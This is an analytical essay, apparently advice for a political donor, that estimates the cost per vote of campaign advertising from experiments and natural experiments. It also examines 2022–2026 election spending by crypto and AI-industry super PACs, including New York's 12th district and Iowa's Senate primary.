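The experiments provide little evidence on television, which takes a large share of campaign budgets. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) provides some from a natural experiment. Federal rules assign almost every county to one media market, and campaigns buy ads for the whole market, so residents of neighboring counties in the same state can see very different amounts of advertising.

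Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural, with about 22,000 people each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, where stations ran thousands of presidential ads in the 60 days before the 2008 election, largely because neighboring Missouri was competitive. Stations in Shelby's market ran fewer than twenty. Spenkuch and Toniatti used 5,924 such comparisons across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Income, demographics and other traits explained less than 1 percent of the difference in how many ads paired counties saw.

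In the raw data, turnout is higher where people see more ads, by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten ads. The relationship almost disappears in comparisons between neighboring counties, which suggests that campaigns advertise where people were going to vote anyway. But showing the average adult about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other did improve that candidate's margin, by roughly half a percentage point.

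Ads may change an election's result without changing total turnout, by changing which party's supporters vote. Spenkuch and Toniatti looked at the voting records of registered Democrats and Republicans living within 25 kilometers of a market border. On the side with about 20 more ads favoring the Democrat, Democrats' turnout rose by almost 2 points relative to Republicans'. Some Democrats seem to have voted because of the ads, while some Republicans stayed home, perhaps because many of the ads attacked their candidate. The two effects roughly cancel in the total. If ads work this way, they could influence an election even though their effect on opinions fades within a week or two.

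Half a point of margin is one vote for every 200 people who vote, or for about 333 adults if 60 percent turn out. Showing each of those adults 22 ads takes about 7,300 viewings, so each cent that a viewing costs adds about $73 to the cost per vote. At an assumed three cents per viewing, a vote costs about $220, close to the estimate based on Gerber's regressions. An effect this small is also consistent with the failure of experiments on late television ads to detect one. The intervals for the two television studies in Kalla and Broockman's average are several points wide, too wide to reveal a half-point shift.

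Border counties are poorer and less populous than the rest of the country, and the ads had almost twice the effect in counties with fewer college graduates, so the effect could be smaller in a wealthy suburban district. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found suggestive evidence that the hundredth ad works about as well as the tenth, which doesn't fit easily with the diminishing returns found in studies of total spending. Both findings could be right if returns to advertising fall only at higher volumes than those in the presidential data, or if campaigns waste more of their other spending as budgets grow.

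### Online ads and survey tests

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, randomly choosing which survey respondents saw real campaign ads. With about 34,000 respondents, they could detect very small effects. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, the ads slightly changed how much people liked the candidates but had no significant effect on whom they planned to vote for. The effects hardly varied with the message, the sponsor or the audience. A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, lists eight wrong numbers in their paper, none of which changes its conclusions.

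Survey experiments should make ads look more effective than they are in an ordinary feed, because participants are asked to watch the ad and then answer questions right away. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested ads in ordinary feeds by randomly choosing where to run them and comparing actual votes by precinct. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the Democratic vote share was small and fairly precisely estimated.

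This result should discourage anyone hoping to swing an election cheaply with online ads, but it doesn't show that they are a worse buy than television. If each ad appearance cost one cent, the whole experiment used about $11,000 of advertising. At $250 a vote, that would buy 44 votes of margin, which would be easy to miss when spread over many precincts. Raising turnout may again be the more promising use. Weschle cites 2023 work by Aggarwal and colleagues as evidence that online ads have at least a small effect on turnout.

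A group may also advertise about a policy without mentioning a candidate. In *Interest Groups and TV Ads*, Khan summarizes experiments by Kalla and Broockman on such television ads. The ads taught viewers new information and could shift their opinions, but ads about immigration did not make viewers more willing to take political action on the issue. It is doubtful whether the changes in opinion last once the ads stop.

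### Why a vote can look too cheap

The Texas figure of $4.29 per vote shows how much a price based on an experiment depends on its assumptions. It counts 14 million people, many of whom would never vote. If one in three votes, the price triples to about $13. The figure also uses the effect measured in January, when no general election campaign was under way. Unpublished data that the researchers gave Kalla and Broockman put the effect of the same ads closer to election day at 1.2 points, which raises the price further, to about $54, or roughly $90 in 2026 dollars. If every new supporter came from the opponent, the cost per vote of margin would be half that. The interval around the 1.2-point estimate runs from −2.3 to 4.7, so the ads might have gained no votes.

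Decay affects what a donor should fund, as well as the price. A spring ad has to produce something that lasts until November, such as a list of likely supporters or money from other donors. Otherwise the campaign has to win the same voters again in the fall, when persuasion is hardest.

Experiments also tend to overstate effects because of where they are run. Candidates who let a researcher withhold their mail or delay their ads are usually safe enough to risk losing a few votes. In four of Gerber's five mail experiments, observers expected the incumbent to win easily. Perry's ads ran when there was little else on the air, while the average market in Spenkuch and Toniatti's presidential races had more than ten times as much spending. Researchers are also more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five more that had found no effect and nobody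 had written up.

The effect measured in an experiment also depends on the message tested. A donor's money will usually pay for a new ad, which may be worse than the one in the study. Working America's flyers in North Carolina would have lost the Democrat support among white voters if the organization had kept distributing them to everyone. Applying the cost estimate from a successful experiment to an untested ad assumes that the new ad will work as well.

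Experiments also leave out the opponent's reply. When researchers assign individual voters at random, the opponent can't tell who received the mail and so can't target a response at them. This makes the estimate cleaner, but in a real race the other side sees the ads and may raise money to respond. The cost of a vote doubles if the opponent answers each dollar with 50 cents of equally effective advertising, and the donor gains nothing if the opponent matches every dollar. A reply is less likely when the opponent has little money or the spending comes too late to answer.

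## Primaries, ballot measures and other low-information races

Kalla and Broockman think persuasion fails in general elections because party labels and familiarity have already settled most people's choice. If they are right, money should persuade more voters in low-information races, where people know little about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. Most congressional primaries fit this description, as do ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law.

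An ad should influence voters more when they know less to begin with. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, cite a long-running academic survey in which 1 percent of respondents couldn't rate the presidential candidates, compared with 20 percent for Senate candidates and 31 percent for House candidates. Respondents answered during or after a general election campaign, so candidates in a House primary are probably even less familiar to voters. The share of Americans who could name their governor also fell from 87 percent in 1947 to 66 percent in 2007, which Sides and colleagues think probably reflects shrinking coverage of state and local politics.

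Primaries also attract fewer voters, which makes each vote more likely to decide the race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a general election and 50,000 in a primary, and in both races every margin up to 10 points either way is equally likely. One more vote then has a 1 in 60,000 chance of deciding the general election and a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the primary. Even if an extra vote cost the same in both races, a donation would be more likely to change the result of the primary.

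### Television ads for lesser-known offices

Sides and colleagues tested the familiarity part of this argument. They collected county results from more than 4,500 general election races between 2000 and 2018, and counted how many more television ads ran for one party's candidate than for the other's in the last two months before the election. Campaigns may advertise where they are already gaining, so the researchers compared each county with itself over time, after removing statewide swings. As a stricter test, they compared neighboring counties in different media markets, as Spenkuch and Toniatti had done for presidential races.

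The table shows how many percentage points of the two-party vote a candidate gains by running 100 more ads than the opponent. It also shows how many ads the two parties ran in the average county.

| Office | Ads in the average county | Gain, all counties | Gain, border counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2,750 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| US Senate | 3,395 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 3,567 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
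| US House | 824 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| State attorney general | 601 | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 167 | 0.337 | 0.352 |

In the border counties, an ad for a House candidate had between four and five times the effect of an ad for a presidential candidate, and an ad for a state treasurer had nearly 20 times the effect. The most likely reason is that ads persuade voters. If they worked by bringing one party's supporters to the polls, an ad for one office would help that party's candidates for every office on the ballot about equally. Sides and colleagues found no consistent spillover between offices, and in the border counties they found no effect on which party's supporters voted. The turnout result conflicts with Spenkuch and Toniatti's finding that presidential ads change who votes.

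Sides and colleagues estimate the cost of a vote at $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor, using 2016 advertising prices. If each vote came from the opponent, it changes the margin by two, so the cost per vote of margin is half as much. Adding about 40 percent for inflation gives roughly $250, $140 and $90 in 2026 dollars. The governor figure is about a third of the lowest credible regression estimate for a close House race.

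The cost per vote of margin could be lower still for attorney general and treasurer. The border-county estimates imply about $25 and $14, if an ad costs as much and reaches as many people as in a governor's race. But those figures rest on far fewer races, and nobody knows whether ads would remain as effective if a donor bought thousands of them for a treasurer candidate. The article gives no price for House races. Stations sell ads to a whole media market, and a big-city market can contain a dozen House districts, so a large share of the audience can't vote in the race.

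All of these were general elections, with a party label beside every name, and Sides and colleagues excluded primary ads from their data. They found that ads do more for unfamiliar candidates, but they didn't measure the effect of ads when voters also have no party label to go on.

### Contests without party labels

In presidential primaries, party labels don't distinguish the candidates, but the leading candidates are well known. Bird and Peress (2025) studied the primaries from 2000 to 2016 in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, using surveys of more than 800,000 people. To isolate the effect of the ads, they looked at people who saw ads meant for a neighboring state long before their own state's primary.

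The ads won votes, and Bird and Peress describe the effects as similar in size to those in general elections, which suggests that removing the party label doesn't make ads much more powerful. But that conclusion depends on which general election study is used for comparison. Bird and Peress's *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections* (2025) estimates that in the 2000 Democratic contest, showing the average person ten positive ads would have gained either candidate about 1.5 points. Per viewing, that is more than ten times the gain in vote share that Spenkuch and Toniatti found. Part of the gap may exist because the effects of ads fade before people vote, since Bird and Peress measured what people told pollsters and Spenkuch and Toniatti measured votes.

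In a crowded primary, unlike a two-candidate race, when one candidate attacks another, the votes the target loses may go to a third. Bird and Peress found that attacks hurt only candidates who were polling well. Those with little support typically gained, apparently because being attacked made them look like serious contenders.

There is less evidence on primaries for Congress. J-PAL reports that an incumbent's mail in a congressional primary produced a 2.7-point gain, or one vote for every 37 people who voted. If each household that got mail contained one voter, and mail cost $3 a household (the guess used earlier), each vote added to the margin cost about $110. The incumbent was expected to win easily, so the result may not carry over to an open contest between candidates voters don't know.

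Tom Smith, a campaign volunteer, describes the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa in an essay first posted on the forum LessWrong. Josh Turek trailed by about 15 points until a super PAC spent some $10 million supporting him, and he won by about 25. Smith credits the money with roughly 75,000 votes of margin, or $130 each, and raises the estimate to $200 to allow for other causes. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. If half the swing would have happened anyway, each vote of margin cost about $270. Smith also chose the race because the swing was so large, and including primaries in which $10 million changed little would raise the average cost.

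The evidence on primaries is much thinner than the evidence on general elections. Sides and colleagues studied 3,859 House general elections, while Kalla and Broockman's average for primaries of any kind rests on seven estimates. None of these studies measures the effect of television ads in a House primary, the kind of race a donor with $3,500 may well be asked to fund.

### Ballot guides in Oregon

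The evidence is better for ballot measures, although earlier regressions gave conflicting results. Elisabeth Gerber (not Alan Gerber) found that spending by groups with money but few members had no effect. Others found that money could defeat a measure but not pass one. Thomas Stratmann compared television advertising across California's media markets and found that it helped both supporters and opponents of a measure.

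*Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2012) describes an experiment that tested the influence of one campaign. In 2008 a political committee called Defend Oregon, which got 80 percent of its budget from seven donors, planned to mail most Oregon households a guide recommending a position on each of 12 ballot measures. The researchers randomly chose 200 of 700 small and medium-sized precincts to receive no guides. Precincts publish their vote counts, so the researchers could measure actual votes instead of survey answers. The committee adapted the guides to each household's likely politics. For example, the conservative version covered government waste and taxes, and the moderate one looked especially even-handed.

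The guides moved the margin by 2.5 to 6 points in the committee's favor on 10 of the 12 measures, including both measures it supported and measures it opposed. Turnout didn't change, and people were no less likely to leave the measures blank, so the guides must have changed how people voted. The other two measures faced almost no opposition, and only a fifth of the targeted households got a guide that mentioned them. Two measures the committee opposed failed by about 2 points and 1 point, and the guides had moved each margin by about 5 points. The mail probably decided both results, assuming it worked as well in the larger precincts outside the experiment.

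Rogers and Middleton put the cost at $1.84 per vote of margin on each measure. This spreads the cost of the mail over all 12 measures, so it applies only to a donor who cares about all of them. A donor who cares about one should count the full cost:

*($0.90 per targeted household × 0.85 of households) ÷ 0.035 = $22 per vote*

That is about $34 a vote in 2026 dollars, a seventh of the lowest credible estimate for a close House race. It is also less than the $40 that Rogers and Middleton give for the mail about abortion in Oregon's Senate race that year.

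Oregon may have been an unusually good place to try this. The state votes by mail, so people could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them. With 12 measures to decide, many probably welcomed a short set of recommendations, whereas they might have thrown away a flyer about one measure. But the average effect of 3.5 points of margin, or about 1.75 points of vote share, is smaller than Kalla and Broockman's average of 3.2 points of vote share for ballot measures. The main limitation for a donor is that somebody first has to put a suitable measure on the ballot, and many states don't let citizens do that.

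### Whether early money causes success

Campaign professionals value early money highly. EMILY's List, which funds Democratic women who support abortion rights, takes its name from the phrase "Early Money Is Like Yeast," because it makes the dough rise. Sides and colleagues found that ads aired in the summer had no effect on general election results, so advertising can't be the reason to give early, at least in those races. An early gift has to work through other people, by winning over party leaders, discouraging rivals or attracting later donors.

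Party leaders pay attention to fundraising. Bonica (2016), in *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, quotes an account of the 2006 elections in which Rahm Emanuel, who ran the House Democrats' campaign committee, judged candidates almost entirely by how much they had raised. The committee gave good fundraisers advertising and strategic advice and shut the others out.

Bonica also found that the candidate who raised the most money won 79 percent of contested congressional primaries from 2010 to 2014. A model using the candidates' experience, education and occupation predicted the winner only 58 percent of the time. But the 79 percent figure has the same weakness as the win rates for general elections, because it is based on all the money raised for the primary, including donations from people who waited to see who was ahead.

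Lawyers provide a better test. In Bonica's data, lawyers running for the House raised an average of $96,098 in their first 90 days, more than double the $44,012 that other candidates raised, and an unusually large share of it came from other lawyers. *Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?*, also by Bonica, reports that lawyers who run win at twice the rate of other candidates, although voters don't favor them. Early money is a plausible explanation for the wins, but so are the endorsements, advice and volunteers that a lawyer's friends can also supply.

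The effect on rivals is harder to establish. Candidates who fall behind in early fundraising often drop out, and experienced politicians are especially quick to do so. Weak fundraising may cause them to quit, or it may reflect a lack of support that would have lost them the election anyway. Either way, a donation can deter only people who haven't yet committed to the race.

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from Battaglini and colleagues, who found that when one of a congressional candidate's top donors dies, the candidate becomes less likely to win later elections. The size of the donor's own gifts doesn't explain this effect, which is larger when the donor was prominent and seems to come from the people the donor knew. This is good evidence that one supporter can be worth more than the checks they write, but much weaker evidence about the effect of someone who gives $3,500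 and tells nobody.

Even an ordinary gift can stand out early in a primary. By Smith's count, the median candidate for an open House seat who raises substantial money has only 28 donors who give the maximum. Smith assumes that a gift on launch day wins about six times as many votes as the same gift near the end. Research makes some premium for early money plausible but doesn't establish its size. *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections* (2025) notes that researchers don't share a definition of "early." Any estimate that uses a multiplier should also subtract what the later donors would otherwise have given to other candidates with similar views.

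### How often a primary is close

Smith reports that about 2 percent of open-seat primaries, those with no incumbent running, were decided by 100 votes or fewer. The count excludes California and Washington, where candidates of all parties compete in a single primary, and Louisiana, which has its own system. Smith's essay doesn't give the years, the number of races or the data source, so readers can't repeat the count.

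Taken at face value, it implies a high chance that a vote matters. A margin within 100 votes could be anything from a 100-vote loss to a 100-vote win, which is about 200 possibilities:

*0.02 ÷ 200 = 1 in 10,000*

An extra 100 votes would therefore raise the chance of winning by one percentage point for a candidate who is sure to finish in the top two. With five equally strong candidates, each has only a 40 percent chance of finishing in the top two, so the chance that one more vote decides the race for a given candidate falls to 1 in 25,000.

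The 2 percent is probably too high for the races that donors care about. If winning margins are spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, 2 percent of races would fall within 100 votes only if about 17,000 people voted in each. Primaries that small are often for the nomination of a party with no hope of winning the district. In a primary with 80,000 voters, the same spread would put 0.4 percent of races within 100 votes, and one vote would have a 1 in 48,000 chance of deciding the result. Smith's own figure for the New York primary he worked on, a one-percentage-point higher chance of winning for every 250 votes, is equivalent to 1 in 25,000 per vote.

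A narrow lead doesn't always win a primary, either, because 11 states require a majority (Cox 2024, *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*). If no candidate gets one, the first-round contest that matters may be the one for second place, which decides who reaches the runoff.

Suppose adding one vote to a candidate's margin in a primary costs $150, a guess that falls between the estimates for governors' races and those for close House races. A $3,500 gift then buys 23 votes, which raise the chance of winning by 1 in 430 if Smith's base rate applies and by 1 in 2,100 in the primary with 80,000 voters. In the general election imagined at the start of this section, the same gift buys 14 votes at $250 each and raises the chance by about 1 in 4,300. The gift therefore raises the chance of winning about two to ten times as much in the primary. At the top of that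 range, most of the advantage comes from the higher chance that a vote decides the race, but at the bottom, most of it comes from the guess that votes are cheaper in a primary.

### Crowded fields and opposing money

The advantage shrinks when other donors notice the same race. Senate general elections are an extreme example. In the average county, Sides and colleagues counted 1,758 ads for the Democrat and 1,637 for the Republican in the last two months of the campaign. Most of these ads canceled out, and the Democrat's 121-ad lead was worth about 0.05 points of vote share by their border-county estimate.

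The same can happen in primaries, especially since super PACs dominate the outside spending in them. Cox built a model of congressional elections in which candidates, parties and super PACs all respond to one another, from the decision to run through the November election. In the model, super PACs have little overall effect because both parties have them, but a simulated ban on one party's super PACs makes the results lopsided. The simulation depends on assumptions about how each group behaves, and it concerns competition between parties more than competition within a primary, but the same logic applies to both. A gift that counters an opponent's spending can be valuable even if the two cancel out, because the candidate would otherwise have been outspent.

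Smith argues that returns barely diminish within a campaign. Canvassers won almost as many votes an hour at less promising street corners as at nearly all the better ones, and the campaign was short of money for basics such as water for volunteers. These estimates come from one volunteer in a single race and concern canvassing more than advertising. Smith also expects a donation to buy more votes in races with less money and cheaper media. A donor choosing among primaries should therefore look for one where the candidate is competitive, the rivals are poorly funded and no large super PAC has taken an interest.

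A gift can also backfire in a crowded field. If two candidates share the donor's views and a third opposes them, helping the weaker ally may split the vote and elect the opponent. This risk is greatest early in the race, when the case for giving is also strongest and nobody yet knows which ally is weaker.

According to Bonica, between 80 and 90 percent of congressional races are either uncontested or in districts that strongly favor one party, so the favored party's primary usually chooses the member without changing which party holds the seat. Winning a safe-seat primary is therefore worth almost nothing to a donor who mainly wants Democrats or Republicans to control Congress, but it can be worth as much as winning a general election to one who cares about an issue that divides the party's own candidates, such as how strictly to regulate AI developers. This depends on the candidates actually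 differing on the issue, which can be hard to establish when the donor knows as little about them as the voters do.

In a competitive district where the nominee has an even chance in November, winning the primary is worth half as much as it would be in a safe seat. It is worth still less if the donor's preferred candidate would be the weaker one in the general election.

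## What single-issue money achieved in elections from 2022 to 2026

Several wealthy donors have spent heavily on elections to advance a single issue. Their results are case records, not experiments. Nobody can see how the same race would have gone without the money, so the result alone doesn't prove whether the money worked. A candidate who loses by 4 points after $19 million of support might otherwise have lost by 20. Case records can still put rough limits on the money's effect, and they include the responses from opponents and other donors that most experiments leave out.

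In 2022, Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a crypto billionaire, spent far more than anyone else in the race, but Flynn finished a distant second to Andrea Salinas. The money may still have won him a lot of votes, since he started out almost unknown.

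Crypto companies appeared to have more success in 2024 with Fairshake, a network of super PACs. Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending, reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) that crypto super PACs spent $133 million on 67 congressional seats in 2024. The largest sum, $40 million, went to the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost and Fairshake took credit. In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

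The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and 2024 was not. The money could have changed the same number of votes both times, or none, so Sherrod Brown's loss in 2024 doesn't show that crypto money can defeat him.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The case closest to this donor's choice is the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. Two rival networks of super PACs got involved in the race. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, whose donors include executives and employees of the AI company Anthropic,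 supports stronger safeguards.

Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 98 percent of scanners reporting, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) put Lasher at 39 percent, Bores at 35, and Jack Schlossberg third at 11.

Spending totals vary with the groups they include. Fortune (2026) put outside spending by AI groups at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. City & State reported about $18 million for Bores, including money from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found a combined $21.3 million in federal records for the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million of that, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026). That leaves about $13.2 million from Public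 First, though Stan puts it nearer $15 million.

These numbers give a minimum cost per vote. If 100,000 people voted, which is a round guess, Bores got 35,000 votes and lost by about 4,000. Even if outside money won him all 35,000, each cost about $540. If those voters would all have chosen Lasher otherwise, the cost was about $270 per vote of margin.

Bores would have won some votes without the outside groups. If the money accounted for a third of his total, each vote it won cost about $1,600, or at least $800 per vote of margin. The earlier guess of $150 for primaries is therefore far too low for a race like this one, probably in part because advertising in Manhattan is expensive. Smith, who volunteered for Bores, had guessed before the election that late donations cost about $875 a vote.

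The effect of the industry's $8 million is just as hard to judge. Bores lost, but Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of the governor, Kathy Hochul. The attacks also brought in money for Bores's side. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $7 million on ads against Bores, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million supporting him, with another $3.5 million pledged by Larsen. Spending in support of Bores eventually came to more than twice the spending against him. Some of that support would probably have come anyway, but if even half of it was a reaction to the ads, Leading the Future's $8 million brought Bores more than $9 million in support.

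The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support since the attacks began. This is plausible, since Bird and Peress found that attacks can help candidates who are polling badly. But Bores's own campaign and the supportive ads ran during the same months, so we can't tell from the rise in support what effect the attacks had.

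Smith's conversations with voters suggest that the money both helped and hurt Bores. Some people repeated claims from the attack ads, and one insisted that a full-page ad was a newspaper article. About half a dozen came round to Bores within a minute of hearing that a major Trump donor was paying for the attacks. But one voter was wary of Bores partly because of Anthropic's support. These are one volunteer's anecdotes, so they are weak evidence of how common each reaction was.

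The loss to a donor who cares about AI policy also depends on the winner, Lasher, who according to Stan had campaigned on AI safety too. In the victory speech, Lasher promised not to take cues from either AI company. Bores could still have been worth a lot, because a member of Congress who has already written an AI law might do more than one who merely votes for such laws. But the two candidates differed less than $27 million of spending would suggest, which also made Leading the Future's victory worth less.

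### Forty points in Iowa

Iowa's Democratic Senate primary that same month seemed to show the opposite. Smith's estimate of $130 per vote of margin comes from this race. Josh Turek gained about 40 points on the early leader, Zach Wahls, and most of that swing appeared in polls taken while the super PAC was spending its $10 million.

A swing that large is unlikely to be due to chance or a bad poll, and Smith knew of no other dramatic event in the race. The result fits the finding by Sides and colleagues that ads most help candidates voters don't know. The swing is decent evidence that $10 million can decide a statewide primary in a cheap media market.

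It is much weaker evidence for the price. An early primary poll mostly measures name recognition, and many respondents who name a candidate aren't committed. If Wahls's real lead was 5 points, the swing was 30 points and the price rises to about $180. If half of that smaller swing would have happened anyway, the price doubles to about $360. There may also be some reverse causation, since a super PAC with private polls has good reason to spend on a candidate who is about to gain support.

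The choice of race matters as much as these corrections. Crypto groups also spent about $10 million in the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Illinois, all of it against Juliana Stratton. Stratton won by nearly 8 points, as White reports. If that money moved no votes, a donor who had funded the spending in both Iowa and Illinois would have paid $20 million for 75,000 votes, or about $270 each. The comparison is imperfect because the Iowa money supported a candidate while the Illinois money attacked one, and Illinois is a bigger state. But a donor has to choose races without knowing in advance where the money will move votes.

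Turek beat the Republican Ashley Hinson in November and won the seat. That makes the primary spending look even more effective, but Wahls might also have won in such a good year for Democrats. If so, the $10 million changed which Democrat won the seat but not which party holds it.

### Anthropic's $20 million and its employees' checks

Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) behind the super PACs. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction, and Anthropic disclosed it only when asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Much of the coverage of these races treated Public First's spending as Anthropic's money.

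Transformer concluded that Public First might be a "paper tiger." In the second quarter, though, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats, according to federal filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That PAC spent heavily on Bores. If Public First Action kept to the restriction, the money it gave the PAC came from other donors.

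A restriction like Anthropic's can matter less than it appears to. If Public First Action would have spent some of its other donations on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that work and free those donations for elections. The gift could also raise the legal limit on the group's election spending, which lawyers usually put at just under half of a 501(c)(4)'s total spending. Under that reading, each restricted dollar spent on education allows almost another dollar of election spending. Donors to such a group would learn more by asking how their gift would change its whole budget than by looking at the restriction alone.

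Employees of AI companies also gave hard money. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average donor had given more than $12,500 in total, which implies about 70 donors, and the median gift was the $3,500 limit. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work in areas related to AI safety.

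Anthropic employees gave Bores $186,000, more than they gave any other candidate. That equals the maximum donation for both the primary and the general election from about 27 people, almost as many maximum donors as Smith counted for the median well-funded candidate in an open seat. Employees gave the second-largest amount, more than $110,000, to Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's AI safety law.

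Transformer describes these gifts as more useful per dollar than super PAC money, because the campaign can spend them on staff or events and controls its own message, while some super PAC money goes to high salaries. The argument is reasonable, but we can't test it on the Bores race because Bores had both kinds of money. The Anthropic employees gave $186,000, about 1 percent of what outside groups spent supporting him. Even if a dollar given directly to the campaign did five times as much as a super PAC dollar, those gifts would have added only about 5 percent to the effect of the outside spending.

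### The two AI networks in November

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats over the 2026 cycle, according to White. About $50 million benefited Democrats and $29 million benefited Republicans. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

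Most of the spending came in the primaries, where Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million, 42 percent of it on Bores alone. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million in cash left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. The network eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, according to Stan, citing WIRED.

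Nobody has given a comparable total for Public First. Subtracting the networks' primary spending and Leading the Future's $10 million from the overall $79 million leaves about $18 million. That remainder includes everything smaller AI groups spent all year, so Public First probably spent well under $18 million on the general election.

A week after Bores lost, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, according to the balances Axios reported. Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. The safety side had put most of its money into one race and could not do much in the others until it raised more.

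The table lists the largest amounts spent on contested seats, where figures are available. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Network and aim | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $13.2 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
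| South Carolina Senate, runoff and general | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 to $4.8 million | Nominated, then lost |
| Alabama 2nd, Republican primary | Public First, for Rhett Marques | $960,000 | Nominated, then lost |
| Colorado 8th, general | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st, Republican primary | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 | Nominated, then lost |
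| Nebraska Senate, Republican primary | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $263,000 | Nominated, then won |

In the table, three of the four Republicans whom either network helped to a nomination lost in November, including one of Public First's two. Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who won Colorado's 8th District, unseated a Republican. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost. A strong year for Democrats would produce these results whatever voters thought about AI regulation, although Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

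In July, a spokesperson for Leading the Future described its goal differently, telling Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." By that standard, money for members in safe seats isn't wasted, because the aim is to have allies in Congress, even if the money doesn't change who wins. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

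### How to win 92 percent of the time

Fairshake reported that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, a success rate of 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) splits the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won 84 of 92 races, or 91 percent, and almost all of that success rate comes from choosing favorites. If the money had no effect, the favorites would still win nearly all of their 74 races, and Fairshake's candidates would win about 9 of the 18 competitive races if those were coin tosses. That comes to around 82 wins, or 89 percent.

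The 10 wins out of 18 don't show that the money failed, either. Eighteen coin tosses often give seven or eleven heads. If Fairshake's spending had raised each candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, a large effect, the expected number of wins would be only 10.8. Distinguishing an effect of that size from luck would take about 100 competitive races, more than any network spends in.

Scoring by dollars also has a problem, because it gives a single expensive race too much weight. White reports that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing candidates, which sounds like a much worse record than 92 percent. But a group that wants to change results has to spend on races it might lose, and Fairshake spent so much on the Ohio Senate race that a win there would have raised the share supporting winners to well over four-fifths.

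Crypto and AI groups both often spend money on safe races. According to White's election guide, 105 of the 171 contests they spent money in were never in doubt, though those 105 received only 18 percent of the dollars. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, so the amount doesn't seem to have depended on how many votes each candidate needed. White thinks this spending rewards loyalty and inflates the groups' win rate.

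Crypto super PACs had a better record in primaries than in general elections. They spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64 percent of it supported winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake's side won one of four races, which accounted for 19 percent of its money. This fits the earlier evidence that persuasion is easier when party labels don't settle the choice. But Fairshake's spending favored the Republican in all four general elections, and it was a bad year for Republicans. In a primary, the national mood affects every candidate about equally. The groups may also have been better at picking likely winners in primaries.

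### Scoring the safety side

Public First got the result it wanted in three of its four contests in the table, or 75 percent. But about 88 percent of the money it spent on those contests went to Bores, who lost. Adding Marques, who won the primary but lost the general election, brings the share spent on eventual losers to 94 percent.

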